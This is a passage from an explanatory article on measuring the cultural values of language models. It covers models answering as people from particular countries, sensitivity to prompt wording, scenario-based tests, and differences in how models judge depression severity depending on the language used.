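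Finally, the researchers told the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. A prompt that the researchers had optimised with real survey answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the human data were national figures, and a real person's answers would probably also be further from their country's average than another country's average is.

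In a separate experiment, GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries when it had to choose, but always picked the neutral option when one was available. An evaluator could present either result as the model's values. The neutral answers don't rule out bias, which might appear only when the model has to choose.

Later work supports the general concern. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave ten survey questions to 12 models and measured how much the answers varied between runs and between wordings of the instructions. In 49 of 117 valid model-question combinations, the sum of these two variations was larger than the spread between the models. Adding them is a deliberately strict method, because it gives a larger total than treating them as independent would.

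Tests based on concrete situations may be more stable. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed models' results by 9.3% on a values questionnaire but only 2.5% on decisions in specific scenarios. This is encouraging for CCBench-Health, which uses real health questions, but its published scores include no margins of error or measure of how much they would change with other wordings.

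Even a reliable match with a group's attitudes can be the wrong goal in health care. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English rather than Chinese. Earlier research found similar differences in people, so a cultural alignment test could count this result as a success, although a Chinese speaker with the same symptoms may need just as much help. A chatbot could respect someone's reluctance to see a therapist by explaining what therapy involves or suggesting a family doctor first, without treating the depression as milder.
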